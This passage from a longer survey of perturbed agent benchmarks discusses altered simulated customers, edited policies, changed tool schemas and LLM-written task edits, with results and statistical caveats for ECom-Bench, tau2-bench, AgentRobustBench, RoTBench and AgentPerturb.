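*ECom-Bench* (2025), a separate e-commerce support benchmark, varied whether its simulated customer was calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. GPT-4o was the agent, and Qwen-Max played the customer. With a calm, patient and clear customer, the agent passed 58.3% of the time. Alone, anger lowered this to 55.0%, impatience to 48.1% and vagueness to 45.0%. All three together lowered it to 40.0%.

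The team ran all eight combinations of traits, so each trait's effect can be averaged over the other two. On average, vague customers lowered the score by about 8 points, impatient ones by 6 and angry ones by 2. That order makes sense, because a vague customer withholds information while an angry one can still give all of it. But there were only 20 tasks, and if each was run three times, chance gives these averages a standard deviation of up to about 5 points. The team also picked tasks that the customer's personality strongly affected, so the drops would probably be smaller on a random set.

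A trait can also change more than its name suggests. The impatient customer in *CRAB-Bench* (2026), another agent benchmark, is in a hurry and becomes curt when the agent asks too many questions. Curt answers may contain fewer details, so a lower score could come from missing information rather than difficulty handling impatience. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) raises a similar concern about simulated users of recommender systems, where a trait meant to control only how long someone browses may also affect what they choose.

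τ²-bench's telecom tasks have two personas, an office worker who is comfortable with phones and a retired librarian whom technology makes anxious. Agents did better with the office worker, as one would expect. Surprisingly, tasks without any persona came out about as hard as the librarian's, or harder. But Barres and colleagues assigned personas to different tasks at random, so the groups may differ in difficulty. A perturbed variant in the sense used here would run every task with both personas.

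### Simulated customers compared with people

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer on 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task. Participants got the same kind of instructions as the simulated user and chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The team then ran the same agent with 31 different models as the customer. The agent had a higher pass rate with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Its highest pass rate, 77.8%, was 14 points above its rate with people. Over 495 human conversations, the standard deviation of the human rate due to chance is only about 2 points.

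People wrote much less than GPT-4o. Of their messages, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. They were also polite less often, in 15.3% of messages compared with 49.0%. In one retail task, where the customer wants to return an air purifier, a participant typed only a name and postcode when asked, wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o explained in full sentences that it couldn't remember the order number, confirmed the return and finished in three turns.

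The human pass rate is an imperfect measure of how the agent would do with real customers, because participants acted out someone else's problem from a written description and may have misread details that a real customer would know. The team also used a language model to remove careless participants. In a test on 51 conversations, it rejected 15, six of which a human reviewer considered good. This filtering could shift the human pass rate in either direction.

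When four models trained specifically to imitate people played the customer, the agent's pass rates were lower than with human customers. Zhou and colleagues say this happened because the models had trouble following the instructions for a complicated role, not because they behaved more realistically.

The team also tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic on 50 of the tasks by changing its prompt to have it reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional messages became rarer.

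With the new prompt, the agent's results with simulated customers also matched its results with human customers less closely. The team sorted tasks into five groups by difficulty and compared the agent's pass rates with the two kinds of customer in each group. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks, grew from 18 to 29 points. With about ten tasks per group, chance alone could produce an average gap of around 15 points, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Still, there is no sign that the more "human" prompt made the benchmark better at predicting results with people.

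### Interpreting a drop caused by an altered customer

If an altered simulated user still follows its script, a drop in score is evidence that the agent depends on some feature of the original user. The drop does not estimate how much worse the agent would do with real customers, because both simulated users differ from real people and the altered one may differ more.

Suppose two agents each pass 75% of tasks with a customer who volunteers every detail. When details are missing, one agent asks for them and the other guesses. With a customer who answers only what the agent asks, the first might pass 70% and the second 55%. This variant would reveal a real difference that the original benchmark did not show, even if no actual customer talks quite like that. But if the altered customer sometimes forgets its own goal, both agents will lose points for mistakes they didn't make. Reading a sample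 of conversations and marking the simulated user's mistakes, as Barres and colleagues did, can separate drops caused by the agents from drops caused by the simulated user.

The size of the drop is harder to validate without people. Zhou and colleagues recommend running broad comparisons with simulated users and repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with human users, to see whether the agents' ranking stays the same. When the simulated customer has been altered, this check should cover both the original and the altered version. If pass rates with human users were closer to those with the altered customer than to those with the original, that would be evidence that the alteration made the benchmark more realistic.

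### Changing the policy document

A policy document is easier to alter precisely than a user's personality. Barres and colleagues wrote a second version of the telecom policy with more specific steps for each type of problem. It slightly improved the pass rates of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with and without a customer. But when the agents already had the full list of correct actions, the detailed version lowered their scores, perhaps because the two sets of instructions confused them. This experiment tests how well the agents use the same rules when they are written differently.

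Editing a rule tests whether an agent follows the text or a habit from its training. The airline policy suits this test. It allows a customer to cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or travel insurance covers the reason. The cancellation tool doesn't check these conditions, so the agent has to. US rules also give passengers 24 hours to cancel many flights for free, so a model has probably seen the 24-hour limit often in training.

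Such a variant could work as follows for an invented customer. The policy sets the current time at 15:00 on 15 May 2024. The customer booked an economy flight at 18:00 on 13 May, 45 hours earlier, has no insurance and wants to cancel because of a change of plan. Under the original policy, the agent should refuse, and the correct final database is the same as the starting one.

The variant's creator changes "24 hrs" to "48 hrs" in the policy. The booking is now inside the window, so the agent should cancel it. The creator calls the cancellation tool for this reservation on a fresh copy of the database and saves the result as the new correct database. The grader compares the agent's final database with that saved copy. An agent that still applies the 24-hour rule leaves the reservation active and fails.

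A 12-hour window tests the same habit in the other direction. The table also includes a second booking, identical except that it was made 20 hours before the conversation.

| Window in the policy | Booking 20 hours old | Booking 45 hours old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours (original) | Cancel | Refuse |
| 48 hours | Cancel | Cancel |
| 12 hours | Refuse | Refuse |

An agent that always applies a 24-hour rule gets four of the six cases right. One that refuses every request gets three, as does one that cancels every booking. Only the agent that reads the policy gets all six. The 24-hour agent fails on the 45-hour booking under the 48-hour rule and the 20-hour booking under the 12-hour rule, so the results should report those two cases separately. If the edit changed the correct outcome of only four of the 50 airline tasks, an agent that always ignored it would lose at most 8 points overall.

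The creator also has to check the customer's script. In one τ²-bench retail task, Ivan Hernandez wants to cancel an order only if the refund can go to a gift card, but under the policy, refunds go to the original payment method. Changing this rule might make cancellation the right outcome, but the tool would probably also need a way to refund to a gift card. The 24-hour rule is simpler to edit because it exists only in the text.

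An agent that fails on the edited rule may have memorized the task rather than the general 24-hour rule. If the benchmark's original answer was to refuse, an agent that remembers it will also refuse under the 48-hour policy. New bookings that were never in the public benchmark can separate these explanations. If an agent refuses a new 45-hour booking under the 48-hour policy, it can't be recalling that task's answer, so its mistake is better evidence of a learned default or careless reading.

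## Tool-calling benchmarks with altered schemas

Tool-calling benchmarks test a narrower skill than customer-service benchmarks do. The model reads a request and a list of tools, then writes a call with the right tool and values. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made 22 kinds of change to 199 such tasks. Average accuracy fell by about 3 points when they misspelled or reworded the text, by 41 points when they added a rival tool with a different advertised price or speed, and by 29 points when the first call returned an error. Both large drops include many cases where the grader rejects a reasonable answer. The team also trained a small model on altered tools, using none of the test tasks, and its accuracy on the price and speed variants rose by 12 points.

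### Four categories of change

Of the tasks, 74 come from API-Bank, 51 from ToolEyes, 32 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) V3, 21 from RoTBench and 21 from ToolAlpaca. A program grades each call by comparing it with the correct one, without using a language model. The team borrowed its category names from reinforcement learning.

| Category | What changes | Example | Who makes the change |
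| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation (4 types) | Typos in the request; new wording for the request, a tool description or a parameter description | "Gene mutation" becomes "gene mutaiton" | A language model |
| Action (6 types) | Extra tools that are plausible but wrong, or a second tool with the same name | `mutation_type.predict_effect` joins `mutation_type.find` | A language model for the plausible tools, fixed rules for the five same-name types |
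| Reward (6 types) | A rival tool and notes on cost or response time | The user wants "the quickest method", and `AddAgenda_1` joins `AddAgenda` | Fixed rules |
| Transition (6 types) | The result of the first call | The tool reports too many requests | The harness, during the run |

GPT-5 mini wrote most of the new text. The team used the older GPT-4o mini for the typos, because stronger models tended to correct them or refuse to add them.

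GPT-5.4 then compared 196 samples of this text with the originals and found none that changed the intent of the task, but it did find some loss of precision. In one tool that draws random numbers, "standard deviation" became "variance measure". If the request gives a standard deviation of 2, a model following the new description might enter the variance, 4, and the grader would count that as an error.

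### When the correct call changes

Here is a tool schema before and after a change of wording. The tool's name is from the benchmark, and the descriptions are invented.

```json
{"name": "country_info.capital",
 "description": "Find the capital of a country.",
 "parameters": {"country": "Name of the country"}}
```

```json
{"name": "country_info.capital",
 "description": "Look up a nation's seat of government.",
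 "parameters": {"country": "The nation in question"}}
```

A call contains the tool's name, the parameter names and the values, but none of the descriptions. New descriptions therefore leave the correct call as it was, provided they keep their meaning, while a new name changes it. For the request "What is the capital of Brazil?", the correct calls are:

| Change | Correct call |
| --- | --- |
| None | `country_info.capital(country="Brazil")` |
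| New descriptions | `country_info.capital(country="Brazil")` |
| New tool name | `cou_info.cap(country="Brazil")` |
| New parameter name | `country_info.capital(nation="Brazil")` |

Whoever renames part of a schema has to update the answer key or translate the call back to the original names before it runs, as Rabanser and colleagues did with `reservationId`.

Two of AgentRobustBench's Reward types abbreviate the name of the correct tool. In the published examples, the original tool stays on the list next to the abbreviated one, but the grader accepts only the abbreviated one. When asked for the capital of Brazil, a small model called `country_info.capital` with the value "Brazil" and scored zero, because the new answer key required `cou_info.cap`. Zhou and colleagues call this name bias, since only the description identifies `cou_info.cap` as the right choice. But the request doesn't include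 any preference about cost or speed, so a user would have no reason to complain about the model's call. If the variant removed the original tool from the list, a failure would be a real error.

### Corrupted names in RoTBench

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark that supplied some of the 199 tasks, did replace names outright. It corrupted the names of tools and parameters for 105 requests at four levels of noise. At the slight level, it added, dropped or changed a few characters. At the medium level, it reversed names or replaced them with random strings. At the heavy level, it shuffled names among the tools or added a required parameter. At the fourth level, it combined changes to tool names with changes to parameters.

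GPT-4 chose the right tool 80.0% of the time with the original names and 58.1% of the time at the combined level. Three university students averaged 88.6% and 85.7%, so the noise made the task only a little harder for people. GPT-4 did no worse with reversed and random names (84.3%), but it fell to 60.0% at the heavy level, where a name could describe a different tool. If newer models behave the same way, a misleading name like `LedgerSuite` for Django's `QuerySet` could cause more errors than a meaningless one like `C17`.

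Small misspellings caused a different kind of failure. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 59.1% at the slight level, but only to 69.5% at the medium level. It tended to correct the misspelled names and so call tools that didn't exist. For example, when a tool was named `predOict_aTge`, a GPT model tried to call `predict_age`. Such corrections caused about a third of GPT-3.5-turbo's wrong tool choices at the slight level. These models are long out of date, but a renaming test can still make a model fail in this way even when it has understood which tool it needs.

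### Drops by category and model

AgentRobustBench tested 21 models, none close to the strongest models of 2026. The table gives percent accuracy on the original tasks and the drop in percentage points for each category. MUA-RL and LoopTool are Qwen3 models with extra training in tool use.

| Model | Original | Observation | Action | Reward | Transition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 70.9 | 4.9 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
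| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 1.9 | 17.1 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3 | 2.8 | −1.0 | 39.7 | 21.8 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9 | 3.4 | 12.0 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| Average of 21 models | 66.3 | 2.7 | 15.0 | 40.8 | 29.3 |

Typos account for most of the Observation drop. They lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points, while new wording in tool and parameter descriptions had almost no effect. However, all the models got the same typos, and some of the typos were unfair. In one audited example, they changed the names of a patient and a doctor, which the model had to copy into the call.

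Much of the Reward drop comes from the two abbreviation types, which make up 288 of the 696 test cases. No model scored above 22% on either. o4-mini fell 60 points to 10.8% on the abbreviation types, but only 13 points to 57.6% on the other four Reward types. o4-mini's true weakness is therefore probably much smaller than the 32.6-point drop in the table.

The other four types are a fairer test because the original tool remains the correct answer and the request does ask for a cheap or fast option. In two of them, the rival tool's name is misleading. For example, a tool called `AddAgenda_Budget` would have a higher cost in its description than `AddAgenda`. ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B, the small model from the Brazil example, chose correctly 20% of the time with misleading names and 35% of the time with neutral ones like `AddAgenda_1`. The name made no clear difference for o4-mini. These tests end after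 a single call, so they don't show whether an agent would recover from a misleading description during a long task.

The Action and Reward drops also come from comparing different sets of tasks. The accuracy on the original tasks covers all 199, but judging by the published scores, each Reward type covers only 102 or 144 of them and each same-name type 125 to 133. The tasks in the same-name subset may be easier, which could explain why MUA-RL-32B seems to do better with an extra tool of the same name. The team suggests instead that the duplicates help the model tell tools apart. The same model lost 6 points with plausible wrong tools, the one Action type that covers all 199 tasks.

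### Errors after the first call

In the Transition tests, the harness returns an error message after the model's first call and grades the second attempt. The model passes if it makes the correct call again, which is reasonable after a timeout but not after a message that the user's credentials are invalid or expired. Sending the same call again can't fix the credentials, and a model that reports the problem to the user scores zero.

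The scores of o4-mini follow this distinction closely. The model lost between 4 and 19 points after a timeout, a server error, a garbled reply or a schema error. It lost 61 points after the credentials error and 64 after the message that it had sent too many requests, both cases where an immediate retry is unwise. It usually retried when that made sense, which is not visible in its average drop of 27.6 points.

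A single error is also an easy test of persistence. When the timeout could recur up to three times, ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

The schema error in AgentRobustBench represents schema drift, which happens when a company changes a tool format that other software relies on. The model only receives a message that the tool's reply didn't match the declared format. The list of tools stays the same, so the test measures how the model reacts to an error rather than whether it can use a changed schema.

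*ReliabilityBench* simulates schema drift by altering a tool's reply, as if it came from another version of the service. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The experiments inject faults into 17.5% of tool calls, and 15% of those faults are schema drift, so it affects about 2.6% of calls. A run with five calls has about a one in eight chance of including schema drift. Gupta reports that the resulting errors carried over into later calls, but gives no score for schema drift alone.

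The separate tests of timeouts, rate limits and partial replies are small. Agents passed 93.75% of runs with rate limits and 96.25% with mixed faults, a difference of two runs out of 80. Rewording the requests with synonyms, irrelevant details and corrections had a larger effect, lowering Gemini 2.0 Flash's pass rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

### Training on altered tools

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether training on altered tools makes a model more robust. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with ToolRL, an existing reinforcement learning recipe. For each training example, the model writes several attempts at a call. A program scores each attempt on its format and on whether it uses the correct tool and parameters, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

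The original ToolRL model was trained on about 4,000 unaltered examples. The team replaced these with 3,905 altered ones, spread evenly over the 16 Observation, Action and Reward types. They left out the Transition types, which occur only while a tool is running. The training examples and the 199 test tasks came from different data sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | No tool training | Trained on original tools | Trained on altered tools |
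| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original tasks | 60.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Observation | 59.4 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Action | 41.3 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| Reward | 16.2 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Transition (left out of training) | 37.1 | 32.3 | 41.2 |

Training on the altered tools raised the Reward score by 12 points compared with training on the original tools, but did not raise the Action score. The team was most surprised by the 9-point gain on Transition errors, which the model had never practised on, and attributes it to the model retrying more persistently.

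The first column shows that training on original tools had lowered the Transition score by 5 points, so about half of this gain only made up for that loss. Under Transition errors, the untrained model lost 23.7 points of accuracy and the model trained on altered tools lost 23.1. By that measure, training on altered tools left the model about as robust as it was before any tool training.

Some of the new persistence is also undesirable, because 46 of the 106 extra passes came from retries after the credentials error or the rate limit. The model gave up without a second call less often (240 times, down from 380) but made slightly more wrong calls (462, up from 428).

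A further experiment better tests whether the gains extend to new types of change. The team trained one model on Observation and Action changes only and another on those plus Reward changes, with the same number of examples. On the Reward tests, the first scored 23.0% and the second 30.3%, compared with 18.8% after training on original tools. Training on other types therefore produced about 4 points of the 11.5-point gain, and training on Reward changes produced the rest. The 4-point gain is statistically significant across test cases, but the team seems to have trained only one model per condition, so part of it could be due to random variation in training. The transfer is also fairly easy, because the Action and Reward types both add a confusing extra tool to the list.

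### Testing with a published generator

These results create a problem for anyone who publishes the program that makes the variants, because a developer can run it on other tasks and train on the output. The model's score on the variants would then rise, even though a search of the training data for the benchmark's tasks would find nothing. Making new variants with a different seed wouldn't help, because the model would have overfit to the kind of change rather than to particular examples.

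*RoTBench* had the same problem two years earlier. Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,077 new requests that GPT-4 had modelled on the 105 test requests, using tools with the same levels of noise as the test. The trained model's accuracy in choosing tools was 12.4 points lower with the combined noise than with the original names, compared with a drop of 21.9 points for GPT-4. Because training included every kind of noise in the test, the smaller drop could come from a general ability to cope with bad names or from practice with these particular corruptions.

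A benchmark's creators can separate the two by keeping a few types of change private and reporting the scores on them separately. If a model loses 5 points on the published types and 25 on the private ones, while earlier models lost about the same on both, it has probably practised on the published types. The private types have to differ in kind from the published ones, since `AddAgenda_2` would be barely new to a model that has practised with `AddAgenda_1`. To keep the private types private, the creators also have to run the tests themselves, because a company that receives the altered tools during an evaluation can train on them later.

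## Workplace tasks with edits written by a language model

A language model can make edits that a fixed rule can't, such as leaving a step out of a lawyer's plan or putting an outdated procedure into a banker's instructions. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write such edits for 50 office tasks and another to check them. Each edit removes, pads or falsifies one thing that the agent reads. The average score of ten models fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on tasks from the APEX-Agents benchmark and from 25.0 to 18.4 on tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. All ten models did worse on both, so the edits probably hurt performance. The size of the effect on any one model is much less certain, because each agent attempted each version only once.

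### Two benchmarks of office work

For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers acted out 33 made-up projects for 5 to 10 days each. The agents work with the resulting emails, spreadsheets and slides, which average 166 files per project. The experts estimated that each of the 480 tasks would take an experienced professional one to two hours. In one of the shorter tasks, the agent has to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts. A language model grades the result against criteria that the experts wrote for the task, about four on average. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 98.5% of 747 comparisons.

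*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks and 604 tools from 32 applications. In one task, the agent collects homework from an email inbox, runs each student's Python file and enters a grade of 10 or 0 in the course software. A script written for that task checks the outcome. The requests are deliberately short and vague, but the agent can work out the missing details from the applications, for example by copying the format of existing entries.

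### Four targets and three kinds of damage

Xu and colleagues edit the user's request, the procedures for doing the task, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the tool schemas, which they call the tool contract. The damage is missing, redundant or incorrect information. They illustrate the 12 combinations with a coding task:

| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
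| User request | No time limit for stored data, though the user wanted one | An earlier request about deployment | The branch `release` instead of `main` |
| Procedures | No mention of a required approval | An obsolete review process next to the current one | "Merge before test" instead of "test before merge" |
| Carried-over context | No error message from earlier in the conversation | A discussion of an unrelated repository | A setting attributed to the wrong module |
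| Tool contract | A required parameter hidden | Several names for one operation | `search-code`, though the server only knows `search_code` |

Wang and colleagues had already altered customers' messages and tool results in customer service, but not the procedures or the earlier conversation.

The branch example would break the team's rules for writing edits, which limit incorrect information to typos, wrong naming styles and similar errors that leave the right answer unchanged. An agent that follows its instructions would put the code on `release` and fail a grader that still checks for it on `main`. Some of the actual edits also broke these rules, including one that pointed the agent to the wrong document for deciding a legal question.

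### How the pipeline makes a variant

First, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads the original task and picks one target and one type of damage that suit it. It's unclear what this step contributed, because every task in the experiment received all 12 combinations.

Next, a language model rewrites the chosen text, using a list of permitted tricks for that target and type. For example, it can add at least 300 words of plausible backstory to make a request redundant, or drop one essential step to make a plan incomplete. It has to keep numbers, dates and names intact, and avoid words like "fake" or "trap" that would give the edit away. A program puts the new text into a copy of the task, so the model can't change the grader.

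For variants with missing information, the pipeline then adapts the success test. It attaches a note of the omitted fact, which a simulated user supplies if the agent asks. The other variants keep the original test.

Finally, a verifier, a language model that did not help write the edit, compares the two versions. It checks that only one target changed, that the goal and the correct answer stayed the same, that at least one route still leads to that answer, and that the task still runs. If any check fails, the pipeline discards the edit and generates another.

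APEX-Agents tasks consist of a single request with no history, so the language model must invent a conversation that fits the request before damaging it and placing it above the request. The damaged procedures are also additions, in the form of a rough plan. If the agent got no plan or conversation with the original task, a lower score could come from the damage or from having a plan at all, since a plan makes an agent more likely to look only in the places it mentions. Running the agents with undamaged versions of the same plan and conversation would separate these effects.

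### The missing multiple

In one APEX-Agents task, the agent has to calculate how much value a company adds by buying another. Investors value the buyer at 17.1 times its yearly earnings (before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). The buyer pays 4.5 times the earnings of the other company, which earns $466 million a year. If investors value those earnings at the buyer's multiple, the deal adds (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million.

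The edit deleted the 17.1 from a plan in the invented conversation. The agent opened the slide deck, looked up only the earnings figure, and answered 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0, which is the price of the acquisition, not the value it adds. The agent had been asked to hold the buyer's multiples constant, so it should have looked for one of them, but it dismissed this instruction as irrelevant.

Xu and colleagues describe the variant as one where the agent must ask the user for the missing multiple, but they also report that the multiple still appears twice in the slide deck. An agent could therefore get the right answer without asking, and a grader that required a question would fail it unfairly. The variant tests whether an agent notices that a plan is incomplete and goes back to the source, which is a useful skill.

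*AppWorld-UL* (2026) more directly tests whether agents ask for missing information. It also removes facts from existing tasks, but only the user knows these facts, and the evaluation checks whether the agent sought them.

### Results for ten models

All agents ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. Each of the 25 tasks has 12 variants, and each variant was run once, so every perturbed score is an average over 300 runs. Toolathlon scores are pass rates in percent. Xu and colleagues say that a partly correct result earns partial credit on APEX-Agents.

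| Model | APEX-Agents: canonical | Perturbed | Toolathlon: canonical | Perturbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 24.0 | 16.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
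| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 24.0 | 18.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

If the edits had no effect, all ten models would score lower on a given benchmark only about once in a thousand experiments. But any single model's drop on Toolathlon is weak evidence. The drops are between 3.7 and 9.0 points, and with 25 tasks, one more success on the canonical version adds 4 points. A canonical pass rate of 25% has a standard deviation of up to about 9 points from chance alone. Relative drops are even less reliable. GLM-5.2 has the largest on Toolathlon, 56%, but it would be 41% if the model had solved three canonical tasks instead of four.

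Identical runs of Toolathlon tasks often end differently. In the 2025 tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 51.9% of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 20.4% all three times, so the outcome varied on almost a third of the tasks.

The 41-point drop for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on APEX-Agents is far too large to be due to chance, but it is hard to explain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the same company, scores almost the same on a general index of ability and lost only 3.7 points. Across all ten models, the more able ones tended to lose a smaller share of their score, but the association was weak and not statistically significant.

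Some of the figures look odd. Eight of the ten canonical APEX-Agents scores are multiples of 4, as they would be if each of the 25 tasks were scored pass or fail. Partial credit would rarely produce that. On Toolathlon, GPT-5.6 Sol's 34.0% isn't possible with one run of 25 tasks, since eight successes give 32% and nine give 36%.

The scores are also weak evidence about the two benchmarks as a whole. Xu and colleagues describe their 25 APEX-Agents tasks as the complete set, but even the smaller revision in Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* has 240. Claude Opus 5 scored 81.0 on the 25 tasks, but fully passed only 43.5% on Mercor's own leaderboard, according to the company's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. Partial credit explains only some of this gap. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* mainly measures the average share of criteria met, and it lists the model at 66.5% on legal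 tasks, its best field. The 25 tasks are therefore probably easier than average. The Toolathlon tasks are those for which all 13 versions finished within the computing budget, which may have favoured quick tasks.

### Which edits did the most damage

On APEX-Agents, damaging procedures lowered scores more than damaging any other target, and redundant information was the most harmful type of damage. On Toolathlon, damaging the user's request lowered scores most, and missing information was the most harmful type. Most of this effect came from requests with a fact left out, perhaps because Toolathlon's requests are so brief that they contain few unnecessary details.

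These comparisons cover only five of the models. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max account for 83% of the five models' total drop, so the ranking of the targets there mostly reflects these two. Each combination has only 125 runs per benchmark (25 tasks for each of five models). By chance, the difference between two combinations can have a standard deviation of up to about 6 points, so combinations that are close together can't be ranked reliably.

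The result for redundant information is the most interesting because these edits are supposed to leave every true fact in place. If they did, the drop on APEX-Agents is evidence that irrelevant text causes some agents to make mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that the target of the damage matters more than its type. They measured how far two combinations of target and type hurt the same tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.45 for pairs with the same target, 0.37 for pairs with the same type, and 0.39 for pairs that share neither. The pattern is faint, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between same-target pairs and pairs that share neither runs from 0.00 to 0.13.

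For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, the team broke down 67 edits to the tool contract.

| Edit | Example | Variants | Drop in points | Change in tokens per successful run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New description | `read_text_file` supposedly reads only certain file types | 19 | 21.1 | +97,616 |
| Fewer options | The calendar tool no longer offers `list` | 6 | 16.7 | −2,452 |
| Removed tool | `read_text_file` is gone | 19 | 5.3 | +11,652 |
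| Added tool | A `zip_folder` tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 | −19,691 |

The altered descriptions lowered the score about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because a false description causes no error message. An agent that calls a nonexistent tool gets an error at once, while one that believes a file is unreadable may never try to open it. This is plausible and fits the finding that rewording that kept the meaning had almost no effect on single tool calls. But the evidence is thin, because the 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four tasks out of 19, and each of the other three drops is a net loss of one.

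### What recovery cost

Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used an average of 73% more tokens on the altered tasks, and successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median successful run used about as many tokens as before. A few runs in which the agent repeated itself raised the average, so only an occasional user would pay much more. The 73% figure is uncertain because the comparison rests on at most 20 successes on the unaltered tasks, 16 from APEX-Agents and 4 from Toolathlon.

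Successful runs took the most work when the tool contract was incorrect. A different variant shows how the extra work arises. Its invented plan named a folder that didn't exist, a search service that wasn't available and the wrong tool for opening documents. The plan included an instruction to check the real tool definitions, but the agent guessed at formats until one worked at step 6. It made the same call at step 2 of the canonical run.

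Detours like this can also lower the score. The agents had 30 minutes for each APEX-Agents task, while Mercor's own agent for version 1.1 allows three hours.

### Thirty audited failures

The team read the 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the canonical version, 20 from Toolathlon and 10 from APEX-Agents. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in two it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining run, it clearly identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and build on it. In other runs, the agent invented identifiers, wrote faulty code, left out a requirement or reversed a professional judgment.

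One of the reversed judgments came from an edited APEX-Agents task about whether a company had to file another 8-K, the form US companies use to report important events. The damaged plan pointed to an internal policy note instead of earlier filings. The agent correctly worked out that the rule covers only completed periods, but it then deferred to a lawyer's draft memo, never opened the final version, and answered that the company had to file.

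The audit explains little of the model's 41-point drop on APEX-Agents. Ten failures in 300 runs lower the score by at most 3.3 points. The rest must come from lost partial credit or from failures that the audit doesn't include.

Some of the 20 failures on Toolathlon may have nothing to do with the edits. The model had passed seven canonical tasks, and it passed 64 of the 84 runs on altered versions of them. If it had a 76% chance of passing each task, edited or not, it would fail about 20 of the 84 altered runs and would still have about a 15% chance of passing all seven canonical tasks on the first try, as it did. Repeating the canonical runs would take little compute and would show how reliably the model passes the unedited tasks.

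It's also unsurprising that no agent suspected tampering, since the model that wrote the edits was told to leave no trace. A person who gets a plan with a step missing would probably blame a careless colleague. The audit includes only failures, so it can't show whether agents that express doubt go on to check and succeed, which would be more useful to know.

### A language model as the judge of validity

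The verifier has both versions of the task, which together show what is missing and where to find it, while the agent has only the altered version. A task can therefore pass the solvability check even if a competent person would be unlikely to work out how to reach the answer. Xu and colleagues report no test with people and no estimate of how many faulty variants the verifier let through.

After several rounds of human review, Vidgen and colleagues had other experts do 96 of their tasks from scratch and still found minor problems in 10%. If 10% of AgentPerturb's variants were impossible to complete and the rest had no effect on scores, the average APEX-Agents score would fall from 70.3 to about 63.3, almost half of the measured drop.

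The existing runs could help find such faults. Harbor, which picked 82 of 6,627 candidate tasks for its Harbor-Index benchmark, warns that a task no leading agent can solve is often broken rather than hard. Using the runs from its ten models, the team could list the variants that every model failed but whose canonical versions several models passed, and have people check those first.

Even a flawless variant with missing or false information mainly tests whether the agent asks and checks. An agent that expects to work alone has little reason to ask, so a low score may reflect its assumptions about the user rather than a failure to notice the gap. Rerunning the same variants after telling the agent in the prompt that the user can answer questions would help distinguish these two explanations.

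## How the generation methods and score drops compare

Researchers have generated perturbed variants in five main ways: filling in templates, rewriting code by fixed rules, putting a program between the agent and its environment, changing configuration files, and having a language model write the edits. The methods differ in how many variants they yield, how they go wrong and what they cost. The choice of method explains little about the score drops, which range from zero to more than 90% of the canonical score. The drops depend more on whether the agent lost information it needed, how strong the agent was, and how the researchers calculated the drop.

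| Method | What it can alter | Number of variants | What keeps the task the same | Typical error | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filled templates | Names, numbers and dates in a request | Product of the values per blank | The same values go into the request and the answer key | Impossible combinations, wrong answer keys | Writing each template |
| Rule-based rewriting | Form and order of code, lists of tools | Practically unlimited | Each rule preserves behaviour, and existing tests can confirm it | A rule fails in a rare case | Careful programming, then almost nothing |
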